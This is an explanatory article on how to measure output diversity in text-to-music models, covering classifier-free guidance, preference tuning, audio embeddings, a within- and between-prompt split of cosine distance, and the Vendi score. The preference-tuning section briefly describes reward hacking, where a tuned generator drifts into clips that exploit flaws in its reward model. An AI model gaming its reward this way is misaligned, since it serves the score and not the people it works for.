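# Measuring output diversity in text-to-music and audio generation models

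## Music generators, preference tuning and audio embeddings

Text-to-music models generate music from a written description, called a prompt. Most produce audio and some produce notes, while closely related models produce sound effects. People usually judge these models by how good their clips sound and how well the clips fit the prompt. Output diversity, a separate property, is how much the clips differ from one another.

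*Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how guidance, a common sampling method, affected the output of a version of MusicLM, Google's text-to-music model. For the prompt "Rock song.", clips generated with guidance had fewer artifacts and better musicality than clips generated without it, but their guitars were very similar. The model had already been tuned on automatic scores, but this tuning cannot explain the difference because both sets of clips came from the same tuned model.

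Very different clips can fit the same prompt. Cideron and colleagues give the example of "A peaceful sunset on a beach", which a gentle bossa nova, an acoustic guitar melody or an electronic soundscape would suit. But some variety is useless, such as a burst of static in response to a request for a rock song. *MusicRL*, an earlier paper from an overlapping team (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), points out that users want clips to differ in things like melody and performance, while musicality and fit to the prompt should stay high every time.

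### From a prompt and random noise to a clip

One second of audio holds tens of thousands of numbers, so most generators work on a much shorter code, which a decoder turns back into sound. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, trace most current systems to two lineages, token generation and diffusion.

*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk et al., 2023) introduced MusicGen, a token model. It represents each second of audio as 50 frames and each frame as four tokens, each from a table of 2,048 entries, so thirty seconds of music take 6,000 tokens. The model fills four positions per step on a staggered schedule, so a clip of this length needs about 1,500 steps. At each step, the network uses the prompt and all the tokens so far to assign a probability to every candidate for each position. The sampler then draws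 one token per position at random from the 250 most likely. Each draw becomes part of the input for all later steps, so small random differences near the start can lead to different pieces. For example, if an early draw suggests a distorted guitar, more distorted guitar becomes more likely.

Token models also have a temperature setting, which divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Lowering it makes the model pick the most likely tokens more often, which reduces variety. Cideron and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.99 for MusicRL by listening for a good balance of quality and diversity.

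A diffusion model starts from noise and works on the whole clip at once. In Stable Audio 3, the system that Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Audio 3*, describe, the code is a sequence of vectors, about eleven per second, with 256 numbers in each. During training the network receives mixtures of a real clip $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the music to the noise. To generate, the sampler begins with pure noise, moves a little way against the predicted direction, runs the network again, and repeats. The base model needs 50 to 100 such steps, and the prompt influences each of them. All the chance sits in the starting noise: the same prompt with the same noise gives the same clip, and fresh noise gives a new one. A faster version of the model, which comes out of further training,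 also adds new noise between steps.

A music generator defines a probability distribution over clips for each prompt. The broader the distribution, the more its samples differ. If most of the probability is on one kind of clip, a user who generates ten songs from the same prompt will hear much the same guitar in most of them.

### Guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the sampling method that the rock song example turns on. It needs a small change in training: for some examples, picked at random, the trainer hides the prompt (20% of the time in MusicGen). The network thereby learns to make two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. At sampling time it makes both, and the sampler goes past the prompted prediction, away from the unprompted one:

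$$\tilde z = z_{\varnothing} + \gamma\,(z_c - z_{\varnothing}).$$

Here $z_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $z_{\varnothing}$ is the prediction without it, and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula returns $z_c$, so there is no guidance. Ho and Salimans write $w$ for what is here $\gamma - 1$, so in their paper 0 means no guidance, and a "guidance of 3" can mean different settings in different papers. MusicGen uses 3.0 in the convention above. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses 4.0 and replaces the empty prompt with a list of faults, such as hiss and clipping, so that the sampler moves away from them.

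The narrowing follows from the formula. In a token model, combining raw scores in this way amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$\tilde p(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma-1}.$$

The ratio in brackets measures how much more likely $x$ is under the prompt than in music generally. Guidance therefore favours music that is distinctive of the prompt over music that merely fits it. Suppose rock songs led by distorted guitar and rock songs led by an organ are equally likely under the prompt, but the ratio is three times as high for the guitar songs. Guidance makes the guitar songs $3^2 = 9$ times as likely as the organ songs with $\gamma = 3$, and $3^6 = 729$ times as likely with $\gamma = 7$.

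This is exact only for a single token. For whole clips and for diffusion models it is an approximation, and Ho and Salimans note that a real network's combined predictions need not correspond to any such formula. They still show the same tendency in a toy example with three clusters of points, where stronger guidance moves each cluster away from the others and concentrates most of its mass in a smaller region. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) likewise attributes the similarity of guided images from one prompt to probability concentrating around the dominant kinds of image while the rare kinds drop out.

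Cideron and colleagues measured the effect of guidance on diversity in music. The average distance between clips from one prompt, on a scale explained below, fell from 0.5 at $\gamma = 1$ to 0.3 at $\gamma = 7$. Their automatic quality score peaked at $\gamma = 3$, so raising $\gamma$ further reduced diversity without improving the score. Raters also compared pairs of clips from the unguided model with pairs from the same model at $\gamma = 3$. They found the unguided pair more diverse 107 times and the guided pair 23 times, with 20 ties. On quality, the guided model won 168 comparisons to 59, with 76 ties, which is presumably why people keep using guidance.

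### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a base model further to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a scoring model standing in for them rates highly. This changes the generator itself, whereas guidance changes how the sampler uses it. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes the standard method in two steps.

The first step produces a score. For MusicRL, Cideron and colleagues put MusicLM on a public website where each prompt returned two 20-second clips, and a user could give a trophy to the better one. They deliberately gave no instructions about what "better" meant. Counting only users who had listened to both clips, they collected 300,000 comparisons. They then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a clip and outputs one number $r$, so that differences between the numbers predict the choices:

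$$P(\text{clip } a \text{ beats clip } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The signal is weak. The reward model predicted 60% of the choices in held-out comparisons, where a coin would get 50%. Members of the team, judging 156 of the pairs themselves, also agreed with the users 60% of the time. Musical taste varies, and a reward model of this kind learns something like the average of it.

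Many projects use automatic scores as the reward instead of listeners' judgments. One version of MusicRL used a measure of fit to the prompt and a predictor of acoustic quality as rewards. *TuneJury* (2026) offers an open scoring model built for preference alignment in music.

In the second step, the trainer shifts the generator towards higher scores. With reinforcement learning, the generator produces clips, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to maximize is

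$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big),$$

in which the KL term measures how far the tuned model's distribution has moved from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the generator can drift into clips that exploit flaws in the reward model, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

This objective has a known best solution, which Herremans and Roy write out:

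$$p^{*}(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}.$$

The best solution has the same form as the guidance formula, a base distribution times a factor that favours some clips. Suppose guitar-led and organ-led songs are equally common in the base model, and the reward model scores guitar songs one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best solution produces about 2.7 guitar songs for each organ song. With $\beta = 0.25$, it produces about 55, so organ songs almost disappear even though the reward model may have rated them only slightly worse. Real training may stop well short of this solution. A reward also doesn't have to reduce diversity, since kinds of clip that it rates equally keep their old proportions relative to each other. But the reward term scores each clip separately, so only the pull towards the base model works against narrowing in this objective.

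Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model. It trains the generator on pairs of clips, one preferred and one rejected, to raise the probability of the preferred clip, relative to the base model, by more than that of the rejected one. Diffusion models have no convenient formula for the probability of a clip, so a common workaround, as Modrzejewski and colleagues explain, is to compare how well the network removes noise from each clip. Preferences can also come from automatic scores instead of people. In *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), the base model generates several clips, and the preferences are based on automatic scores for qualities such as production quality and fit to the text.

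### Encoders, embeddings and cosine distance

Comparing waveforms is a poor way to measure how similar two clips are. Delaying a recording by a hundredth of a second changes nearly every number in its waveform, but the piece sounds the same. Researchers therefore pass each clip through an encoder, a network that turns audio into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers called an embedding. Clips should get similar embeddings if they resemble each other in ways that mattered during the encoder's training.

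Many encoders take only short excerpts. The encoder that Cideron and colleagues trained to measure diversity takes four seconds of audio, and MuLan, the music-and-text encoder behind MusicLM, takes ten. The usual way to handle a 30-second clip is to cut it into windows, embed each window and average the vectors. Averaging loses the order of events, so a clip with a quiet half followed by a loud half gets much the same vector as one with the halves swapped.

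Researchers can also average the segments' scores instead of their embedding vectors. To measure how well a clip fit its prompt in MusicRL, Cideron and colleagues compared each of three ten-second segments with the prompt and averaged the three scores. The two methods can give different results for the same clip, so researchers have to report which one they used.

The standard way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine distance,

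$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 0.04 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are 1 apart. The fall from 0.5 to 0.3 under guidance was a fall in the average of this distance.

Four encoders come up constantly in work on generated music, and they learned quite different things.

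- **VGGish** learned to classify sounds in general, and Copet and colleagues used it to compare MusicGen's output with real recordings.
- **PaSST**, which Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, list among the standard audio classifiers, learned to assign the labels of AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds and music.
- **CLAP** learned from pairs of recordings and descriptions to place each recording near its own text; *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (2022) presents a widely used version that accepts clips of varying length.
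- **MERT** learned to fill in hidden stretches of music, with one set of targets for acoustic detail and another for pitch, as *MERT* (2023) describes.

None of these tasks required judging whether two clips sound alike to a listener. The encoder that Cideron and colleagues built comes closer, since it learned to tell whether two excerpts belong to the same recording, but this is still a proxy for perceived similarity.

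### Why a score for single clips is not enough

Reward models and quality predictors score one clip at a time, so their average scores don't measure diversity. One such predictor is Audiobox Aesthetics, which was trained on 97,000 annotated clips to rate attributes such as production quality and enjoyment. If ten rock songs each score 4.5 out of 5, the average is 4.5 whether the songs are all different or all the same. Listening tests for quality have the same limitation. In the MusicRL tests, listeners preferred the two main tuned models to the base model in 83% and 74% of decided comparisons, but each comparison involved only one clip from each model. A generator that returned the same excellent clip for every "rock song" prompt could win just as often.

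*DRAGON* (2025) reports training a music generator purely to raise a score for the variety of a whole batch of clips. The score rose by about 41%, but the music became distorted because the score doesn't measure quality. Conversely, averaging the scores of individual clips can't measure how alike they are, because likeness is a property of the set.

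## Variety for one prompt and variety across prompts

A diversity score measures different things depending on which clips are compared. Within-prompt diversity is how much clips generated from the same prompt differ from one another. A generator lacks it if someone enters "calm piano piece" four times and gets nearly the same melody each time. Cross-prompt diversity is how much a generator's outputs differ from one prompt to another. A generator lacks it if "calm piano piece", "wedding salsa" and "slow doom metal" all produce clips with the same tempo and the same soft electronic drums.

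A model can have variety within a prompt without variety across prompts, or the reverse. One model might produce a single fixed piece for each prompt, so that "wedding salsa" always returns the same salsa. Its within-prompt diversity is zero, but someone who tried a hundred prompts once each would find it very varied. Another model might respond to every prompt with soft electronic pop but never repeat a tune, so its outputs vary within a prompt but differ little in style from one prompt to the next.

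Music also varies within a single piece. A progressive rock song that moves from acoustic guitar through an organ solo to a choir varies a great deal, while a drone hardly varies at all. A generator could return the same varied song every time, or ten drones that sound very different from one another. In ordinary speech, "diversity" covers all these kinds of variety, so researchers running a listening test have to tell raters which kind to judge.

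Encoders take short windows of audio, and how researchers combine these windows determines whether variation within a piece affects an automatic diversity score. Averaging each clip's windows removes most of that variation. If researchers instead pool the windows from all clips and compare them individually, ten copies of one eventful song will look diverse.

Which kind of diversity matters depends on the use. In *VidTune*, Huh, Fraser and colleagues (2026) watched eight video creators use Suno, a commercial music generator, to find soundtracks for their own videos. The creators generated an average of 15 tracks each in a half-hour task, and one wanted four or more alternatives, instead of two, when editing a track. People who work like this need within-prompt diversity, because extra options help little if they all sound the same.

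### Average distance between clips from one prompt

The usual measure of within-prompt diversity starts with $k$ clips from one prompt. An encoder turns them into embeddings $e_{i1}, \dots, e_{ik}$, where $i$ is the number of the prompt, and the measure is the average cosine distance over all pairs of different clips:

$$\bar d_i = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{j<l} d(e_{ij}, e_{il}).$$

Four clips make six pairs. If their distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the prompt's score is 0.2. The last step averages the scores of all the prompts, weighting each equally.

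When the encoder is CLAP, this measure is called the CLAP Conditional Diversity Score (CCDS). "Conditional" means that the prompt stays fixed while the clips vary. In a small listening test, covered in a later section, CCDS ranked four sound generators in the same order as the listeners did. Cideron and colleagues averaged distances the same way but used a different encoder, so their values aren't directly comparable with CCDS values.

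The average over prompts can hide differences between them. A tuned model might become repetitive on rock prompts and more varied on ambient ones while its average stays the same. Anyone who has computed the scores $\bar d_i$ can report their spread or plot them with little extra work.

### Splitting the total spread

Cross-prompt diversity is harder to measure. Clips from different prompts differ partly because of the prompts and partly by chance, since even clips from the same prompt differ. Averaging the distances between clips from many prompts combines these two effects, but with cosine distance they can be separated exactly.

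Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the embeddings, so they can all have length 1. Then

$$d(u,v) = 1 - u\cdot v = \tfrac12 \lVert u - v\rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared straight-line distance. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the previous section become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance between them is 0.08, and half of that is the 0.04 found before.

For any set of such vectors with mean $m$, the average of $u \cdot v$ over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is $m \cdot m$. The average cosine distance is therefore $1 - \lVert m \rVert^2$. If all the clips have the same embedding, the mean has length 1 and the average distance is 0. The more the embeddings point in different directions, the more they cancel and the shorter the mean.

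Suppose there are $N$ prompts with $k$ clips each. Write $m_i$ for the mean embedding of prompt $i$ and $m$ for the mean of everything. Averaging inside each prompt, and then over prompts, gives the within-prompt spread

$$W = 1 - \frac1N\sum_i \lVert m_i\rVert^2,$$

and averaging over all $Nk$ clips at once gives the total spread $T = 1 - \lVert m \rVert^2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

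$$T - W = \frac1N\sum_i \lVert m_i\rVert^2 - \lVert m\rVert^2 = \frac1N\sum_i \lVert m_i - m\rVert^2 = B.$$

The middle step works because $m$ is the average of the $m_i$. The quantity $B$ is the spread of the prompt means around the overall mean, so

$$T = W + B.$$

This is the classical analysis of variance applied to embeddings. Rizzo and Székely (2010) proved a more general version in *DISCO analysis*. They showed that the total spread of grouped data equals a within-group part plus a between-group part when spread is measured by straight-line distance raised to any power above 0 and up to 2. Squared distance, and with it cosine distance, is the case where the power is 2.

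Researchers can also split $W$ further if they normalize each window's embedding to length 1 and don't rescale the averages. $W$ then divides into the spread of windows within a clip and the spread of clip means for one prompt. This separates variation within a clip from variation between clips.

Figures can be hard to compare because the identity requires self-pairs, which match a clip with itself and always have distance 0, while CCDS and similar scores leave them out. A prompt with $k$ clips has $k^2$ ordered pairs, of which $k$ are self-pairs, so leaving them out multiplies $W$ by $k/(k-1)$. A $W$ of 0.30 becomes 0.60 with two clips per prompt, 0.40 with four and about 0.34 with eight. The version without self-pairs better estimates the distance between two new clips because it doesn't depend systematically on the number of clips generated.

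### Two failures with different signatures

Here are three imaginary models, with invented numbers, on the same large set of prompts.

| Model | $W$ | $B$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Model that repeats itself for each prompt | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Model that ignores its prompts | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The repeating model has lost two thirds of its within-prompt spread, so a user who asks it for ten rock songs gets much the same song ten times. The model that ignores its prompts still produces ten songs that differ as much as the base model's, but it produces much the same mixture for salsa as for doom metal.

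$B$ rises in the repeating model partly for a mechanical reason. As clips from one prompt become more alike, their mean gets longer and moves away from the centre of the whole collection, even if its direction stays the same. In the table, the average squared length of the prompt means rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Scaling every mean by the same factor to match that increase would raise $B$ from 0.25 to 0.32. So most of the rise to 0.35 comes from repetition and doesn't show that the music for different prompts has become less alike. A tuned model's higher $B$ therefore doesn't make up for its lower $W$.

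Some of the rise could be real, though, if tuning also makes the music for different prompts less alike, just as guidance moved the clusters farther apart in Ho and Salimans's toy example.

Small samples distort $B$ as well. The mean of a few clips varies by chance, so prompt means differ even when the prompts have no effect. Suppose the third row of the table came from only seven clips per prompt. A model that ignored its prompts, and so had no real cross-prompt spread, would be expected to give that row's figures, $W = 0.30$ and $B = 0.05$, if its clips were 0.35 apart on average.

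There is a simple way round this. Take the average distance between clips from different prompts and subtract the average distance between different clips from the same prompt. The result estimates how much of the distance the change of prompt adds, and chance wobbles cancel out on average. For a formal test, Rizzo and Székely use the ratio

$$F = \frac{B/(N-1)}{W/\big(N(k-1)\big)},$$

here rewritten for cosine distance and equal numbers of clips. It is around 1 when the prompts make no difference. With seven clips for each of many prompts, the three models in the table would get about 5, 21 and 1. To see whether a value is larger than chance would produce, one shuffles the prompt labels among the clips, recomputes $F$, and repeats this a few hundred times. If hardly any shuffle reaches the real value, the prompts do affect the output.

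A more awkward limitation is that $B$ depends only on the prompt means. Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional, and half of the clips for one prompt point north and half south, while half of the clips for another prompt point east and half west. Both means are zero, so $B$ is zero, although no clip from one prompt resembles any clip from the other. Rizzo and Székely showed that with powers of distance below 2, the between-group part is zero only if the groups have the same distribution. Running the same split with Euclidean distance can therefore reveal such a case. The means probably rarely cancel this neatly in practice, and cosine distance has the advantage of matching published scores.

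### What one clip per prompt can show

Generating music is slow, and a fixed budget covers the most prompts when each prompt gets only one clip. *MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) took this approach, generating one clip for each of 10,000 sampled prompts per prompting method, and found that the musical features of the output changed little when the prompts became more diverse. The average distance in such a set estimates $T$, but it cannot be divided into $W$ and $B$. With $k = 1$, every clip is its own prompt mean, so the formula returns $W = 0$ and puts everything into $B$.

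For the three models in the table, this design would give about 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35. Both failures lower the score, but the score doesn't show which one occurred. A model with $W = 0.30$ and $B = 0.15$, which responds only weakly to its prompts, would get the same 0.45 as the model that repeats itself. Worse, a model with $W = 0.10$ and $B = 0.45$ would match the base model's 0.55, even though any user who generated twice from the same prompt would notice the repetition.

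A second clip per prompt is enough to fix this. One pair of clips gives only a very rough estimate of a prompt's variety, but the average over a few hundred prompts can be quite precise. So 400 prompts with two clips each are much more informative than 800 prompts with one.

Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, tried to avoid repeated generations. They argue that ordinary diversity scores don't separate variety that comes from the prompts from variety that comes from the model. Their example is two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird from the image generator DALL·E 3. One set shows many breeds in response to similar prompts. The other shows the same dog and the same bird in a range of scenes, because the prompts specified those scenes. The second set gets higher ordinary diversity scores, although less of its variety came from the model.

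Their main score adapts the Vendi score, which expresses variety as an effective number of distinct items, but a simpler variant shows the idea better. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of two prompts and $q_{ij}$ for the similarity of the outputs they led to, it is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^2\, q_{ij}^2}.$$

The score is one divided by a weighted average of the squared similarity between outputs, with the most weight on pairs whose prompts are similar. "Upbeat rock song" and "energetic rock track" are therefore treated almost as the same prompt, and the score falls if their outputs are alike.

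The method needs prompts that resemble each other. If all the prompts were unrelated, with similarity 0, only the self-pairs would remain, and the score would be 1 for any model. The score may also credit the model with differences that the wording asked for, since "upbeat" and "energetic" are slightly different requests. Jalali and colleagues tested the method on images, video and text, where it recovered the known order in experiments with a controlled amount of variety. It needs a similar check on music before anyone can assume it works there, and two clips per prompt seem the safer choice for a new study.

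### The same distinction in language models

The distinction between the two kinds of diversity came to music research from work on text. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a 7-billion-parameter language model before and after preference tuning with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. Per-input diversity was the diversity of the 16 summaries for one post, averaged over posts. Across-input diversity was the diversity of a set of 500 summaries, one from each post.

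Kirk and colleagues used three measures: the number of distinct word sequences, the average cosine distance between sentence embeddings, and how often sentences contradicted rather than implied each other. On the first two measures, the model had much lower per-input diversity after reinforcement learning than before, and slightly lower across-input diversity. There was no meaningful difference on the third. A separate trial on general instructions also showed no clear effect, which they attributed to the measures being designed for short texts.

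They read the small fall in across-input diversity as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few kinds of output even when asked for many. Splitting the total spread casts doubt on this reading. One output per input gives $T$, which includes $W$, so if $W$ falls a lot and $T$ falls only a little, $B$ must have gone up. On the embedding measure, then, the summaries of different posts had not become more alike in the sense of $B$, and the fall in $T$ could come entirely from less randomness in the summary of each post. This doesn't rule out a shared house style that embeddings of meaning would miss, and the split doesn't apply to counts of word sequences. But across-input diversity measured with one output per input can't establish that a model has become less responsive to its inputs.

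Kirk and colleagues also found that per-input diversity dropped further when they strengthened the pull towards the starting model. This is surprising, since the pull ought to limit narrowing, and they had no explanation for it. It would be worth knowing whether the same happens with music.

### Vague prompts, wrong music and noise

A low $\bar d_i$ isn't always a fault. A prompt that fixes the tempo, the key and each instrument leaves little to vary besides the tune, whereas the prompt "music" allows any kind of music. Huh and colleagues collected some evidence on how a prompt's detail affects variety while testing VidTune, a soundtrack tool from Adobe that rewrites a user's prompt into several variants. For each of ten video scenes, they wrote a short prompt, such as "lively busy music", and a long one that might specify indie pop at 130 beats per minute with acoustic guitar, a bouncy bass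 line and plucked strings. They generated eight tracks for each of the 20 prompts, four from the original wording and one from each of four rewritten versions, and computed the average CLAP distance within each group of four.

| Average CLAP distance | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Four tracks from the original prompt | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| One track from each of four rewritten prompts | 0.29 | 0.16 |

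With the original wording, tracks from short prompts were further apart than tracks from long ones, as expected. The evidence is weak because each figure is based on only ten prompts, and the scores for short prompts had a standard deviation of 0.09. Huh and colleagues instead tested the difference between original and rewritten prompts, and found no significant difference over all 160 tracks. For short prompts, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.29, which was not quite significant ($p = 0.079$), although a measure of how clearly the tracks fell into two groups did increase significantly. Rewriting long prompts changed nothing, which they attribute to long prompts already specifying so much that a couple of added words hardly matter.

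The first row of the table also measures something different from the second. It measures diversity within a single prompt, using four tracks from that prompt, while the second measures the total spread of four tracks from four rewritten prompts. The extra 0.07 for short prompts is therefore roughly what the new wordings added, and the generator itself was no more varied. This makes no difference to a user who typed one prompt and got four tracks, but it matters a great deal when comparing generators. Many products rewrite prompts behind the scenes, so a tester who sends the same text ten times may be measuring the effect of the rewriting.

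Within-prompt scores are therefore comparable only on the same prompts. If a base model were tested on "rock song" and a tuned model on paragraph-long descriptions, their scores would differ even if tuning had changed nothing. A good evaluation uses both vague and detailed prompts and reports the results separately. A loss of variety should be easiest to detect on vague prompts, where outputs vary more to begin with. The creators Huh and colleagues interviewed also tended to use vague prompts when they wanted to explore.

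High scores need as much suspicion as low ones. If the base model's clips in the earlier table were randomly reassigned to the prompts, "wedding salsa" might get a string quartet, a techno track and a lullaby. The clips would be the same, so $T$ would still be 0.55. But the prompts and clips would no longer be connected, so $B$ would drop to about zero and $W$ would rise from 0.30 to about 0.55. Measured by average pairwise distance, a generator that ignored its prompts would have nearly twice the within-prompt diversity of the base model. Any training method that weakens the link between prompt and music will therefore tend to appear to increase variety.

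A fall in $B$ would reveal this, but a high $B$ doesn't prove that the music fits the prompts. A model that always returned harp music for "rock song" and rock for "harp solo" would have the same $B$ as one that got both right, because $B$ measures only how much the music differs between prompts. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of fit, either from listeners' ratings or from the similarity between a clip's embedding and its prompt's.

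Damaged audio has a similar effect. Suppose a model returns the same rock song eight times out of ten and a burst of static the other two times, and the encoder gives static an embedding orthogonal to the song's. Then 32 of the 100 ordered pairs have distance 1, the rest have distance 0, and $W$ is 0.32. This is slightly higher than the base model's 0.30, although this model produces only one song. Occasional failures among good clips inflate the score, but a generator that produced only static might score low, since an encoder may well give all bursts of static similar embeddings. Tuning that only removes the occasional failures will therefore lower $W$, which looks like a loss of diversity even though the model has improved. Listening to the most distant pairs quickly shows whether they are different songs or broken ones.

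Even when every clip is clean and fits the prompt, an average distance does not show how the clips are arranged. Ten clips might be five copies each of two songs that are a distance of 1 apart, or ten different songs, each about 0.56 from all the others. $W$ is 0.50 in both cases. The Vendi score, computed from the same cosine similarities, is 2 for the two repeated songs and 6 for the ten different ones.

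## The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2023) took the idea for the Vendi score from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat's diversity by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten. If one species makes up 99% of the trees, the effective number is close to one, even if dozens of rare species share the remaining 1%.

Ecologists calculate diversity from each species' share of the population. Generated clips don't come sorted into categories, and two rock songs can be partly alike, so Friedman and Dieng compute substitutes for these shares from the similarities between clips.

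### From similarities to an effective number

To score $n$ clips, which may all come from one prompt:

1. Pass each clip through an encoder and rescale its embedding to length 1.
2. Build an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of clips $i$ and $j$. With cosine similarity, which is one minus cosine distance, every entry on the diagonal is 1.
3. Divide the whole matrix by $n$, so that the diagonal adds up to 1.
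4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$.
5. Compute their Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$, counting $0 \ln 0$ as 0.
6. The score is $e^H$.

Geometrically, each embedding is an arrow of length 1. One can rotate the axes of the embedding space, keeping them at right angles, so that the first axis captures as much of the arrows' squared length as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The eigenvalues are the average squared lengths along these axes. They add up to 1 because each arrow has a squared length of 1, and they are never negative, so they can stand in for the species shares.

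If all the clips are identical, all the squared length lies along one axis. One eigenvalue is 1, the entropy is 0 and the score is $e^0 = 1$. If the $n$ embeddings are all at right angles, there are $n$ eigenvalues of $1/n$, the entropy is $\ln n$ and the score is $n$. Every other set scores between 1 and $n$. A score of 6 means that the set is as varied as six clips whose embeddings are all at right angles.

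The similarity function must produce a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarity always does, but listeners' ratings might not. If listeners rated clip A identical to B, and B identical to C, but found nothing in common between A and C, one eigenvalue would be negative and the score would be undefined.

### Duplicates that leave the average distance unchanged

Take four clips that form two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs. Their matrix is

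$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the entropy is $\ln 2$ and the score is 2. Of the six pairs of different clips, two have similarity 1 and four have similarity 0, so the average similarity is ⅓.

Now suppose that every pair in a set of four clips has similarity ⅓. When all pairs among $n$ clips have the same similarity $s$, one eigenvalue is $(1 + (n-1)s)/n$ and the other $n-1$ are $(1-s)/n$. For this set, the eigenvalues are ½, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅙, and the score is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.46. The average similarity is again ⅓, so this set has the same average distance as the previous one, even though the previous one contains only two songs.

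Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this when they compared 2,500 molecules from each of eight molecule generators. One generator, a hidden Markov model, had the third-highest average dissimilarity (0.871) but by far the lowest Vendi score (251), while the others scored between 475 and 537. They examined 250 of its molecules and found groups of exact duplicates. The groups were so different from each other that the duplicates hardly affected the average.

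Average distance is also a poor guide for making a set more varied. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, looked for the arrangement of 16 points in a square with the greatest average distance. That arrangement has four coinciding points in each corner and an average of 0.91, while points spread evenly over the square averaged only 0.71.

Average distance also flattens out as variety grows. For $m$ equally frequent kinds of clip that have nothing in common, the average distance, including self-pairs, is $1 - 1/m$. Going from 10 kinds to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

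The Vendi score is not necessarily the best alternative. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures, including Vendi, on simulated points and on embeddings of real text. They built sets of 10,000 items and changed one property at a time: the number of groups, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the groups lay. Several measures beat average pairwise distance on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which summarises a graph built over the embeddings, performed best overall. Nobody has run such a comparison on generated music.

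### An encoder that crowds everything together

Suppose four clips all have a pairwise similarity of 0.8. The eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is about 1.80, which nominally means fewer than two distinct clips out of four. But some encoders give high similarities to nearly all music. If 0.8 is the lowest similarity an encoder gives, even for a salsa and a doom metal track, then 1.80 is the highest score four clips can get. Two identical pairs would score 1.38 with the same encoder. The range for four clips is therefore 1–1.8 instead of 1–4, and losing half the distinct songs lowers the score by only 0.42.

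Scores from real experiments are often this compressed. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran several writing methods for language models 15 times on each prompt and computed the Vendi score of each set of 15 texts from their cosine similarities. The average scores ran from about 1.5 to 3.5 out of a possible 15. If every pair of texts in a set had a similarity of 0.8, the set would score 2.65, in the middle of this range. A reader can't tell from the scores whether the texts were really so repetitive or the encoder gives high similarities to any two texts on the same subject.

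A set can look diverse under one similarity function and uniform under another. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions that different people had written for the same photograph. They measured similarity by shared word sequences and got an average score of 4.88 out of 5. A function that compared meanings would presumably have given a much lower score, because all five captions described the same scene.

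Reading a Vendi score as a number of songs requires reference scores from the same encoder. One is the score of $n$ real recordings from unrelated genres, which shows how high scores get in practice. If four such recordings score 1.8 out of a possible 4, a generator that scores 1.7 on four outputs is doing well. Another useful reference is the score of a set with known duplicates.

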